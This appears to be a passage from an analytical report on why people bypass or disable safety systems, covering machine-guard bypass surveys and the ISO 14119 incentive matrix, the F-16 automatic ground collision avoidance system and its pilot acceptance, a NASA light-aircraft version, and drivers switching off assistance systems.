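Almost a third of operators regarded the safeguard as harassment and said their machine did not need one, which is the closest the study came to measuring trust. The sample did not include operators who had left their guards in place, so this finding cannot show whether operators bypassed the guard because they had a low opinion of it or formed that opinion afterwards to justify the bypass.

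### The survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports a newer survey by the insurers' research institute, the IFA. The institute recruited 839 people, most of them safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. On average, they estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had bypassed safeguards, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also exposes people who do not know about it.

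The fall from 37 to 27.2 per cent does not necessarily show progress, because the two figures measure different things. The 2006 study estimated the share of safeguards that were bypassed, and the newer survey estimated the share of machines with a bypassed safeguard. If a factory has ten machines with four safeguards each, and workers bypass one safeguard on each of five machines, they have bypassed 12.5 per cent of the safeguards but affected 50 per cent of the machines. The older figure also covers only metalworking, while the newer one covers all sectors.

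For wood and metal companies alone, the newer survey's figure is 39.6 per cent of machines. If each machine has several safeguards, workers could now be bypassing far fewer than 37 per cent of safeguards, or about as many as before. Both headline figures are also averages of people's estimates, which varied widely in the newer survey, and nobody counted the machines. In the newer survey, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years and 18.5 per cent thought it had increased. This is weak evidence of progress because it relies on memory.

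Differences between types of safeguard are more informative, because the same people judged all of them:

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said workers bypass it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences and covers | 32.1% |
| Light barriers, two-hand controls, pressure-sensitive mats | 14.9% |

DGUV attributes this to people generally finding light barriers and similar devices less of a hindrance. That would be expected if people bypass safeguards because they hinder work, but ease of bypassing may also play a part. According to the 2006 report, mechanical guards are usually simple to bypass, whereas sensor-based devices are much harder. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, because the safeguards that interfere least with the work also tend to be the hardest to disable.

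Respondents most often named fault clearance as an occasion for bypassing guards (63.3 per cent), followed by set-up and adjustment (52.1 per cent) and repair (51.1 per cent). In all three tasks, a worker may need to watch the machine move at close range. A designer who thinks mainly about normal production can easily overlook these tasks.

### Managers who tolerate bypassing

In the newer survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass, and only 16.9 per cent could definitely rule this out. Where managers tolerated bypassing at least sometimes, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had bypassed safeguards, against 22.9 per cent where managers did not. For permanent bypasses, the estimates were 10.9 and 5.7 per cent of machines. Reports of accidents caused by bypassing were also more common in the tolerant companies, at 36.8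 against 17.9 per cent.

The 2006 study had already pointed to the employer's influence. In nearly 60 per cent of its cases the company tolerated bypassing, and in about 14 per cent operators said that the company expected it of them. In 19 of the 202 cases, the machine manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown that a bypass was possible.

The newer figures probably overstate the effect of tolerance. The survey asked whether a superior had known about a bypass, and the more bypasses a company has, the more likely a superior is to come across one. Frequent bypassing could therefore lead respondents to give the answer that DGUV interprets as tolerance. Company size may also explain part of the gap. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, respondents reported both more superiors who knew (59.1 per cent, against 45 per cent in large companies) and more machines with bypassed safeguards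 (37.1 against 23.1 per cent).

Strict management would not solve the problem even if tolerance explained the whole gap, since safeguards were still bypassed on an estimated 22.9 per cent of machines where managers did not tolerate it. Eurogip, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, quotes Stefan Otto of the IFA as saying that superiors are the best protection only until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that resist tampering.

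### A matrix for finding the incentive

The IFA turned the results of the 2006 study into a matrix that designers, buyers and operators can fill in for a particular machine. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), a guide whose title means "incentive to bypass safeguards on machines", explains the procedure. Someone who knows the machine takes one safeguard at a time, lists every task it affects, and works through these steps for each task:

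1. Check whether the machine's design permits the task in the operating mode that the worker would use.
2. Check whether the worker can do the task without bypassing the safeguard.
3. If both answers are yes, imagine that the safeguard is absent and rate each possible benefit as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear).
4. Rate the incentive as *high* if either answer was no, *present* if there is at least one + or ++, and *low* if every benefit is 0.

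Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, reproduces the table with eleven kinds of benefit, including speed, precision, a better view and less physical effort. An invented example for the interlocked door of a lathe, with only two of the benefits, could look like this:

| Task | Permitted in this mode? | Possible without bypass? | Faster | Better view | Incentive |
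|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining a batch | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Changing the workpiece | Yes | Yes | + | 0 | Present |
| Measuring and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | + | ++ | Present |
| Clearing a fault | Yes | No | – | – | High |

The door's overall rating is the worst rating of any task, which here is high. The guide forbids averaging the ratings because a worker who bypasses the door to clear a rare fault may leave it bypassed during production. Averaging in the three tasks that cause less trouble would understate that risk.

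The manufacturer could add a mode that runs the lathe at a safely limited speed with the door open. The worker could then clear faults without bypassing the guard, and the rating for that task would fall to "present" if the slow speed still delayed the work. Where workers often reach into the machine, a light barrier might suit them better than a door, but it would be a poor choice for a lathe that could throw out a broken tool.

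Users weigh a safeguard's drawbacks against its benefits. The matrix covers only the drawbacks and has no column for trust. If a safeguard does not hinder the work, the worker gains nothing by bypassing it, whatever they think of it. The guide also describes the probability of bypassing as directly proportional to the benefit of doing so. The 2006 study cannot support such an exact relationship because it examined no machines with intact safeguards for comparison. The ratings are also coarse, because "present" can mean a slight convenience or a large gain in output. The guide accepts that a rating of "present" does not predict whether workers will bypass the safeguard, which also depends on individuals and company culture.

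### From workers' misconduct to a design defect

German law requires workers to use safeguards as intended. In *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012), Ralf Apfeld, who worked on the 2006 study, places an earlier duty on manufacturers. The EU Machinery Directive requires them to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as intended use. Apfeld argues that if a safeguard obstructs the work, a manufacturer can foresee that people will bypass it. He recommends first removing the incentive to bypass, then making a bypass harder and enabling the machine's controls to detect one.

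The matrix makes this duty easier to check. According to the 2011 guide, a machine with a high incentive to bypass its guards fails the directive's basic safety requirements, so it must not carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. IFA's *A new app* (2018) adds that companies must not put such a machine into service. A rating of "present" also indicates a need for improvement, and the guide advises buyers to look for a solution with the manufacturer or consider not buying the machine.

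The method is also part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocked guards, whose third edition, *Safety of machinery*, appeared in September 2024. Under the procedure that Pilz reproduces, a designer who finds an incentive to bypass a guard must first try to remove or reduce it through better design or another operating mode. The designer adds extra measures against bypassing only where that is impossible, so fitting a hard-to-fool coded switch is not an acceptable substitute for redesigning a door that makes the job impossible.

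A legal duty on manufacturers does not guarantee a usable machine. About half of the machines with bypassed safeguards in the 2006 study carried the CE mark, though they predated the matrix. Manufacturers also have limited control over how customers use their machines. DGUV later warned in guidance that machines running outside their specification may break down more often, which creates more occasions to bypass safeguards. A good rating at delivery can therefore go out of date when the customer changes the product or the pace of work.

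### A test of a tool for machines in use

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) describes a tool intended to cover what the matrix leaves out. The tool is for machines already in use and lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, including production pressure, workers' habits and managers' tolerance as well as poor design. Five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities in four plants in Quebec. Workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities. The companies volunteered and the practitioners chose the machines, partly for known bypasses, so these results do not show how common bypassing is.

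The results support the decision to assess each task separately. On one wrapping machine, workers bypassed the light curtain while wrapping bags but not during cleaning or maintenance. The practitioners also said that incentives could differ enormously between activities. The companies attributed most of the bypassing to productivity, as respondents had in the German study.

Haghighi and colleagues report 82 per cent satisfaction with the tool. This is the average share of "yes" answers from four companies to six questions, such as whether the tool was easy to use, excluding two unclear answers. It does not show that the tool can predict bypassing. The practitioners first recorded whether workers were already bypassing each safeguard, and the tool's "probability" largely repeated that answer. The tool rated every bypassed safeguard "significant" or "high" and every intact one "moderate" or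 "low". To test prediction, researchers would have to rate machines before workers start using them and check later which safeguards the workers had bypassed.

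## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can switch it off, so its developers had to make a system that pilots would seldom want to disable. This priority is similar to the one in the standard for interlocked guards, which requires designers to try to remove the incentive to bypass a guard before they make bypassing harder.

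The system is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, unaware of the danger or noticing it too late. Fighter pilots run this risk when they become disoriented or pass out in a hard turn. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, traces the system to research that began in 1984 and describes a business case that the Defense Safety Oversight Council developed in 2005 and 2006. According to the business case, the rate of such crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems, and fighters could meet the Pentagon's target of halving accidents only with an automatic system. The Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014.

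### From prediction to pull-up

Niedober and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the projected path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it carries out a recovery at the last moment and returns control to the pilot as soon as the threat has passed.

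The recovery on the F-16 is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The software compares the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if this recovery began now. As long as that path clears the terrain with a margin for error, the software leaves the pilot in control.

In May 2016, Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times over the radio to recover. Even complete trust in the warnings would not have helped an unconscious pilot act on them. The system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above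 the ground.

By 2021 the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional Report Commends AFRL for Life Saving Collision Avoidance Technology*. The system must have been on in each case, but the count does not show how often pilots switched it off or whether any crashed while it was off.

### The nuisance budget

The system's design priorities are, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the requirements behind each. To avoid doing harm, the system must let the pilot interrupt a recovery. It must also stay inactive if a component it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it must stay inactive during landings and should take over only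 after an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Researchers used flight tests in the 1990s to find out when the system could take over without annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify runs in which they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. For each pull-up, the researchers measured the number of seconds left before even an aggressive recovery would only just clear the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over with less time than that left, pilots do not regard the recovery as a nuisance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the *nuisance budget*.

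Earlier attempts to define a nuisance used height above the ground. Time works better because the height an aircraft needs depends on how fast it is descending. At 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 180 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 10-degree dive and almost 900 in a 60-degree dive. A fixed height that suited the steep dive would trigger many needless recoveries in shallow ones. The Alaskan terrain alarm, with its fixed 700-foot threshold, had a similar problem.

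Niedober and colleagues use the 1.5-second limit to argue that a warning system can never be free of nuisance warnings. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning must therefore come at least two seconds before the last possible moment, which is half a second earlier than the limit allows. An automatic recovery need not allow for the pilot's reaction time. The argument assumes that pilots judge a warning as strictly as a takeover, which is doubtful because an early warning interferes much less with their flying. Still, the argument explains why giving the system more authority can make it less of a nuisance.

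The late trigger also reduces protection somewhat. The software has to start the recovery slightly early to allow for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and its own model of the manoeuvre, and all these allowances must fit within the 1.5 seconds. An earlier trigger could tolerate a worse map or a larger navigation error. Because of the first two priorities, Auto GCAS also does not start a recovery in some situations, such as during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

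Its developers nevertheless designed it so that, if switched on, it could have prevented up to an estimated 98 per cent of past crashes of this kind. That estimate does not show what share of the system's recoveries are necessary, which matters more to a pilot deciding whether to leave it on. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. If that is right, a slightly more protective system that occasionally made false recoveries could have prevented far fewer crashes in practice.

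### Two risk settings and an off switch

Pilots can choose between two settings. The "norm" setting has safety margins that suit most flying. The "min" setting shrinks them, which reduces protection but lets pilots fly very low without triggering needless recoveries. Pilots on low-level missions can therefore use "min" instead of turning the system off.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. This is plausible, since a pilot who can disable a faulty system risks less by trying it. The switch also fits the order of priorities, because the requirements for not interfering include being able to turn the system off. But it also makes the system easy to bypass completely, so the design depends on pilots having little reason to turn it off.

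### What test pilots and engineers said

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, a team from the Air Force, NASA and California State University, Northridge, studied the people who had developed and tested Auto GCAS before its introduction. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, they surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and observed test missions and professional gatherings. All 15 pilots had flown with the system, and they had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Lyons and colleagues drew on the same case study, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

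According to Lyons and colleagues, the test pilots trusted the system most of all because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also knew from training and test flights that it was highly reliable, could see on a display when it was about to act, and had learned to fly the recovery manoeuvre themselves. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was based on the system's performance (its few false alarms and its test record) and its process (the display and the familiar manoeuvre).

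Some of the pilots' trust came from other people. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they had trusted the system more, even before flying with it, because they thought highly of the teams behind it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. Trust was reduced by rumours that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with a different system.

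The test pilots tended to describe the system as useful for the fighter community but not for themselves. Nearly all mentioned a colleague who had died in this kind of crash, but one remarked that a pilot does not take off expecting to hit the ground. Some people in the Air Force even believed that such crashes weed out weak pilots. A pilot who expects little personal benefit from the system has little reason to put up with interference, which may be why false alarms mattered so much to the group. This attitude may also help explain why promoters of Auto GCAS said it improved combat capability as well as safety, although Koltai and colleagues mainly connect this to funding, because combat systems often had priority.

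Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability on a graph where a diagonal line marked a perfect match. The 11 pilots who completed it generally began on the distrustful side of the line and moved closer to it with experience, but stayed slightly below it. The researchers attribute this partly to the "healthy skepticism" that test pilots learn in training. The pilots estimated both values themselves, so the graph shows only that they believed their trust was about right.

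Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. When asked which of ten levels of automation they were comfortable with, 80 per cent of the engineers and about 65 per cent of the pilots chose a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it has done. Only 46 per cent of the engineers correctly guessed the pilots' answer, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the engineers understood what pilots wanted.

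Both groups had a professional stake in the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the groups' answers too positive. Ordinary squadron pilots had not spent years testing the system and could not be sure it wouldn't interfere with their flying.

### What squadron pilots said

*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, conducted soon after the Air Force introduced the system in 2014. Only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system from training, reputation and uneventful flights. The paper tests a standard model of technology adoption, in which people find a technology more useful if it seems easy to use, and use it if they find it useful. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use, but ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness.

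This fits the user's sum if pilots leave the system on because they expect it to help. However, the pilots answered all the questions in one survey, so those who left the system on may have come to see it as useful afterwards, as operators in the German factories may have judged a guard unnecessary after bypassing it.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* outlined a longer, four-year study of how operational pilots' trust would develop. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report from the first year's interviews that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Healthy scepticism again contributed, as did the system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved.

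Saves may have influenced opinion of the system because they are unusually visible. When a machine guard keeps a hand out of a press, usually nobody notices, and the worker remembers only the delay. Auto GCAS records data on every recovery, and a video of the Arizona save became public in September 2016. A few well-documented rescues can give pilots a reason to value a system that has never acted for them. Pilots learn little from these rescues about how often the system acts needlessly, so the rescues are better evidence of its usefulness than of its reliability.

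Ho and colleagues also found that pilots attributed the system's faults to hardware problems, which helped preserve their trust. This may be fair if the software was sound and a component had failed. But a system that isn't working gives no protection, whatever the cause, and pilots who keep trusting it after every fault can come to overtrust it.

### A cue that could change how pilots fly

Before the system takes over, two arrowhead symbols called *chevrons* move in from the left and right of the head-up display, a see-through screen in the pilot's line of sight. They meet in the middle when 1.5 seconds remain and the recovery begins. The chevrons make the system more transparent, since pilots can see a takeover coming and manoeuvre first themselves.

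The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested aircraft under development generally preferred them off, and those who tested aircraft for operational use preferred them on. The objection was that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how low they could fly. Three of the 15 said that having Auto GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower with it. After later interviews with squadron pilots, Ho and colleagues also concluded that the chevrons could change how pilots fly, which they had not expected.

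The chevrons accurately show pilots when the system will act, and a competitive pilot can use that information to fly closer to the limit. This is risk compensation, and it complicates the claim that transparency builds the right trust. Lyons and colleagues recommend such cues to designers but caution that they could encourage riskier flying.

If the system prevented 98 per cent of these crashes, pilots would have to take 50 times as much risk before as many died as without it. This assumes that the system would still prevent 98 per cent of crashes on the riskier flights. It may not, because the figure comes from past accidents, in which the pilots were not relying on an automatic rescue.

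Koltai and colleagues suggested measuring the effect with a simulator experiment that compares the altitudes chosen by pilots who fly with chevrons and pilots who fly without them. The interviews can show only that some pilots expect a change.

### Why the cause of acceptance is uncertain

None of the trust studies had a comparison group, such as a squadron with the same recovery system but more false fly-ups. Infrequent nuisance activations, training, the chevrons, a familiar manoeuvre and the off switch were all part of one programme. Pilots said each contributed to their trust, and false alarms seem to have mattered most, but people's accounts of why they trust something are not reliable evidence of the cause. Pilots might have accepted the system just as readily without the chevrons, or rejected it despite excellent training if it had interfered once a month.

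The studies also rely on pilots' accounts of the system rather than records of when they switched it off. Pilots might turn it off mainly on low-level missions, as the Alaskan pilots did with their alarm. The saves are consistent with wide use but don't rule this out.

### A version for light aircraft

NASA has developed a similar system for small planes flown for pleasure, training or private travel, which have a much worse accident record than airlines. It checks three escape routes, a climb straight ahead and climbing turns to the left and right, and acts only when the last remaining one is about to become impossible. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated a version for the Cessna 172, a common single-engine plane, on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

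The system's ability to prevent crashes was tested in more than 60,000 simulations with random combinations of speed, attitude, wind and terrain. The system intervened in 49,804 of them, and the simulated plane missed the ground in 98.45 per cent of those cases. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains at speeds close to a stall, where a light aircraft lacks the power to climb away.

To test how often the software would activate unnecessarily, the researchers took the recorded positions of real Cessna 172s flying near Los Angeles between January and April 2021. They estimated bank angle and other missing values, then ran each flight through the software to find out when it would have taken over. Of 8,241 flight segments, 34.05 per cent contained at least one activation. There were 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or about two an hour. Because the flights were recorded, the software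 never took control from a pilot, and no pilot could have switched it off. However, an F-16 pilot thought that even one false recovery might be enough to make pilots switch the software off.

Most of these activations occurred near runways, often when pilots were practising repeated landings and take-offs. A sudden takeover at that point could be dangerous. The software already suppresses activations within rectangles drawn around known runways, which reduced the number of activations in the March recordings from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles. Larger rectangles would suppress more of them but leave a larger area without protection.

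The 34 per cent figure is a rough estimate of the nuisance rate. Hook and colleagues judged some activations on a training flight to be warranted, because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from a runway. Others came from errors in the recorded altitude or position, and the reconstruction left out the wind. These problems are unlikely to explain most of the activations, because in the simulations the system usually intervened while the plane was still comfortably above the terrain. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version favours protection over avoiding nuisance activations, and may need to give up some protection for a better balance.

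The Cessna version's protection figure is almost the same as the F-16's 98 per cent, but it measures the share of simulated interventions that avoided the ground, while the F-16's measures the share of historical crashes that the system was designed to prevent. Neither figure accounts for pilots switching the system off. If private pilots had the Cessna version switched off in half of the dangerous situations they met, its protection in practice would fall to about 49 per cent.

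A high nuisance rate may not be inevitable in light aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports low nuisance from an experimental system that combined another version of NASA's software with a commercial autopilot. The flight tests covered 53 flights and 61.3 hours, including flying at 500 feet and operations around airports. At the rate Hook and colleagues calculated, that many hours would have produced about 120 activations. The difference could come from the software and its tuning, but also from the type of flying, since a planned test programme may contain fewer of the repeated practice landings that caused so many activations near Los Angeles.

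## Driver assistance systems that can be switched off

For cars, unlike the F-16, there are records of which systems people leave on as well as drivers' own accounts. Surveys by several organisations suggest that about half of drivers switch off at least one assistance system, but researchers in the United States who checked the settings in thousands of cars found most systems on.

### What the systems do to the driver

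*Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead. It usually comes with a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake. Both act only when a crash looks imminent, so they rarely interrupt normal driving.

*Lane departure warning* beeps, flashes or shakes the steering wheel when the car starts to leave its lane and the driver has not signalled. *Lane keeping assistance* also steers the car back or lightly brakes the wheels on one side. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) note in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* that lane alerts are much more frequent than collision warnings in normal driving, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling. On narrow roads, a driver who moves out to pass a parked car may also feel the wheel pull back towards the parked car.

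*Intelligent speed assistance* finds the speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both, and warns a driver who exceeds it. Some versions also slow the car. The system can interrupt the driver many times on one journey, and it makes mistakes. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, Passingham describes cars that misread an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50, or a weight limit of "3 t" as a speed limit of 30.

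### What drivers say

The German Road Safety Council, or DVR (2026), commissioned a survey of 507 truck drivers. According to Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems*, 59 per cent said they switched systems off, 19 per cent frequently and 40 per cent occasionally. Lane keeping was by far the least popular system, with 56 per cent switching it off. DVR describes these drivers as doing so regularly, but only 19 per cent said they switched any system off frequently, so the 56 per cent probably includes many who do it occasionally.

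Some of these drivers had good reason to switch a system off. BG Verkehr, the German accident insurer for the transport trade, tells truck drivers in its leaflet *Fahrerassistenzsysteme* to leave their systems on, but accepts that they may briefly switch off lane keeping in roadworks where overlapping markings cause false warnings. The 59 per cent would include drivers who switched it off only in those conditions.

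In January 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners and found that 54 per cent turned off at least one of five driver assistance systems at least some of the time. Most people who switched off speed assistance felt they didn't need it, while half of those who switched off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

The Australian insurer AAMI reported a much lower figure from a June 2025 survey of 2,007 car drivers, in which one in five said they turned safety features off (*Car safety features giving Aussie drivers the ick*, 2025). Of those, 45 per cent had turned off or turned down their lane systems and 16 per cent their emergency braking, or about 9 and 3 per cent of all drivers surveyed. Some press reports have wrongly applied the larger percentages to all drivers. Smy, in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study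 shows*, writes that 16 per cent of Australian drivers admitted to turning off emergency braking, which is about five times the share in the survey.

| System | Which?, UK car owners | DVR, German truck drivers | AAMI, all Australian drivers surveyed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping or lane warning | 42% | 56% | 9% |
| Speed assistance | 46% | 16% | – |
| Emergency braking | 34% | 5% | 3% |

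In all three surveys, more drivers switched off lane systems than emergency braking, as the argument about performance costs predicts. The rates can't be compared across surveys, because each survey asked different people about different habits.

### Why Australian figures run from 20 to 60 per cent

Two months after AAMI's survey, another Australian insurer, IAG, surveyed 2,024 drivers and got a figure of 60 per cent. The survey was part of a study with Queensland University of Technology, which Hines summarises in *New IAG study*. Both insurers used the polling firm Pureprofile, so neither the two-month gap nor the pollster is likely to explain the threefold difference.

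One likely cause is that AAMI surveyed car drivers in general, while IAG, according to Paint & Panel, surveyed only people whose vehicles had assistance systems. Drivers without a system can't switch one off, so the size of this effect depends on how many of AAMI's respondents had one. CarExpert's *Australian drivers reluctant to trust new car safety tech, study finds* cites a survey in which 76 per cent of drivers owned a car with some form of driver assistance. If that held for AAMI's sample, its 20 per cent would become about 26 per cent of drivers with equipped cars. However, Hines cites a projection that about 40 per cent of Australian vehicles will have such systems by 2031. If fewer than 40 per cent of AAMI's respondents had them, the figure would be above 50 per cent, close to IAG's. The difference in samples could therefore explain most of the gap or very little of it, depending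 on what counts as driver assistance.

Wording also matters, because someone who silences one beep on one road can truthfully say they have turned a safety feature off. The longer the list of features, the more likely a driver is to have turned off at least one. Accounts of IAG's own result differ in this way. Mulach, in *Driver assistance tech can save lives*, reports that up to 60 per cent switch off at least one function, whereas the fleet managers' association AFMA writes that 60 per cent regularly switch off features they distrust or find frustrating. Mulach's version is easier to reconcile with another IAG result, reported by Hines, that 57 per cent of drivers use the systems regularly. If both percentages describe the whole sample, at least 17 per cent both use the systems regularly and switch something off.

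Drivers may also be wrong about which systems their cars have. In the DVR survey, 12 per cent of truck drivers did not know exactly which systems their truck had.

### Annoyance, trust and training

Of the drivers who had switched features off, 69 per cent told AAMI they found them annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23 per cent felt they did not need them, and only 13 per cent said they did not trust them. The German truck drivers gave answers similar to those of the Alaskan pilots, who valued their terrain system but silenced it. Almost 80 per cent of the truck drivers considered assistance systems useful, yet 53 per cent felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms. Just under 37 per cent distrusted the systems, a higher share than in AAMI's Australian survey.

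IAG nevertheless concluded that trust is the main influence on use, because drivers with high trust were twice as likely to use the systems regularly. This could be true even if few drivers give distrust as their reason for switching a system off, since a driver who calls it "too sensitive" is partly describing its reliability. But use could also build trust, because people who leave a system on have more chances to see it work.

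The study also included supervised drives with 50 participants. Four of them (8 per cent) reported no barriers to using the systems before the drive, and nine (18 per cent) did afterwards. This suggests that experience can remove some objections, but these were participants' own reports, and nobody had yet recorded whether they left the systems on in their own cars.

In *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) attributes the truck drivers' behaviour mainly to a lack of training. About 32 per cent had received no instruction, and another 45 per cent had received only informal advice from colleagues. But ETSC doesn't report whether trained drivers switched systems off less often, which the survey would have to show to support that conclusion. Training would also do little to help a driver whose truck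 keeps misreading the markings in roadworks.

### What researchers found in parked cars

Observers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, checked the settings of cars that customers brought to dealerships for service, rather than relying on drivers' memories. They recorded only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so the setting reflected the driver's choice, or at least a default the driver had left alone.

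In an early study of Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (IIHS, 2017) describes a broader check of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers, in which 51 per cent had their lane systems on and at least 90 per cent had other crash avoidance systems on. The difference between the two kinds of system is strong evidence that lost performance affects whether drivers leave a system on, because it appeared among the same owners at the same dealerships.

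Cox and colleagues repeated the check in 2023 on 2,384 vehicles at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. This time 87 per cent had a lane system on. Part of the rise from 51 per cent comes from the brands in the sample, since Mazdas and Volvos made up 60 per cent of it and their owners rarely switched the systems off:

| Brand | Cars observed | Lane system on | Main type of lane alert |
|---|---|---|---|
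| Mazda | 718 | 99% | Driver chooses vibration or sound |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | Vibration |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | Vibration |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | Vibration, then sound |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | Sound |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | Sound |

Without Mazda and Volvo, the overall figure falls to about 73 per cent, still well above 51. Use also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo between the two studies, although the earlier one included only 38 Hondas with lane keeping. The increase therefore seems real but smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

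### Did less intrusive systems cause the rise?

Between the two checks, more manufacturers replaced beeps with vibration, and the two brands that still relied on sound had the lowest use. The share of vehicles with lane keeping, which steers the car, also rose from 44 per cent in the earlier check to 99 per cent in 2023. After allowing for brand and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that cars with lane keeping were 54 per cent more likely to have their lane system on than cars with only a warning. The size of that effect is very uncertain because only 22 cars had just the warning.

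Systems that correct the steering are popular, even though they seem more intrusive than systems that beep. As with Auto GCAS, giving the system more authority may make it less of a nuisance, in this case because a correction helps the driver. Cox and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the lane keeping systems drivers most often left on intervened sooner and prevented more drifting than the less popular ones. Drivers may tolerate a lot of intervention if it comes when the car really is drifting.

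But manufacturers had also made the systems harder to switch off. In the earlier check, drivers could turn off the lane system with one push of a button in every model except the Volvo XC90, which required them to go through a menu. Active lane keeping was on in 86 per cent of the XC90s. By 2023 about half the cars in the sample used a menu, and those cars were 15 per cent more likely to have the system on. Because the design had also become more acceptable to drivers, it is unclear from the overall rise how much each change contributed.

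In a small comparison of Mazda cars, some had a button that switched lane keeping off until the driver switched it on again, while others required drivers to use a menu to do this. Lane keeping was off in 1 per cent of the cars with the button and none of the cars with the menu. An easy off switch made almost no difference where drivers had little wish to use it. The comparison is flawed because the cars with the menu also had a button that switched several systems off for a single trip, and observers could not see how often drivers pressed it.

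Drivers' habits and preferences also matter. Cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have speed warnings on as cars with it off, after allowing for brand. Some people may leave settings alone, or like all kinds of assistance.

### Reconciling the surveys with the settings

A driver who tells Which? that they sometimes turn lane keeping off may still arrive at a garage with it on. Suppose half of all drivers switch it off on one trip in ten. Then 50 per cent of drivers surveyed would report turning it off at least some of the time, but it would be off in only 5 per cent of cars checked at random. The 5 per cent figure is more useful for estimating protection, provided that drivers don't switch the system off on the most dangerous trips.

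The two kinds of evidence also come from different places. The American cars came from well-off, mostly urban areas and from brands whose manufacturers had agreed to take part. Lane keeping can go wrong more often on British country lanes. The IIHS observers recorded only settings, so they could not tell whether drivers heeded the warnings.

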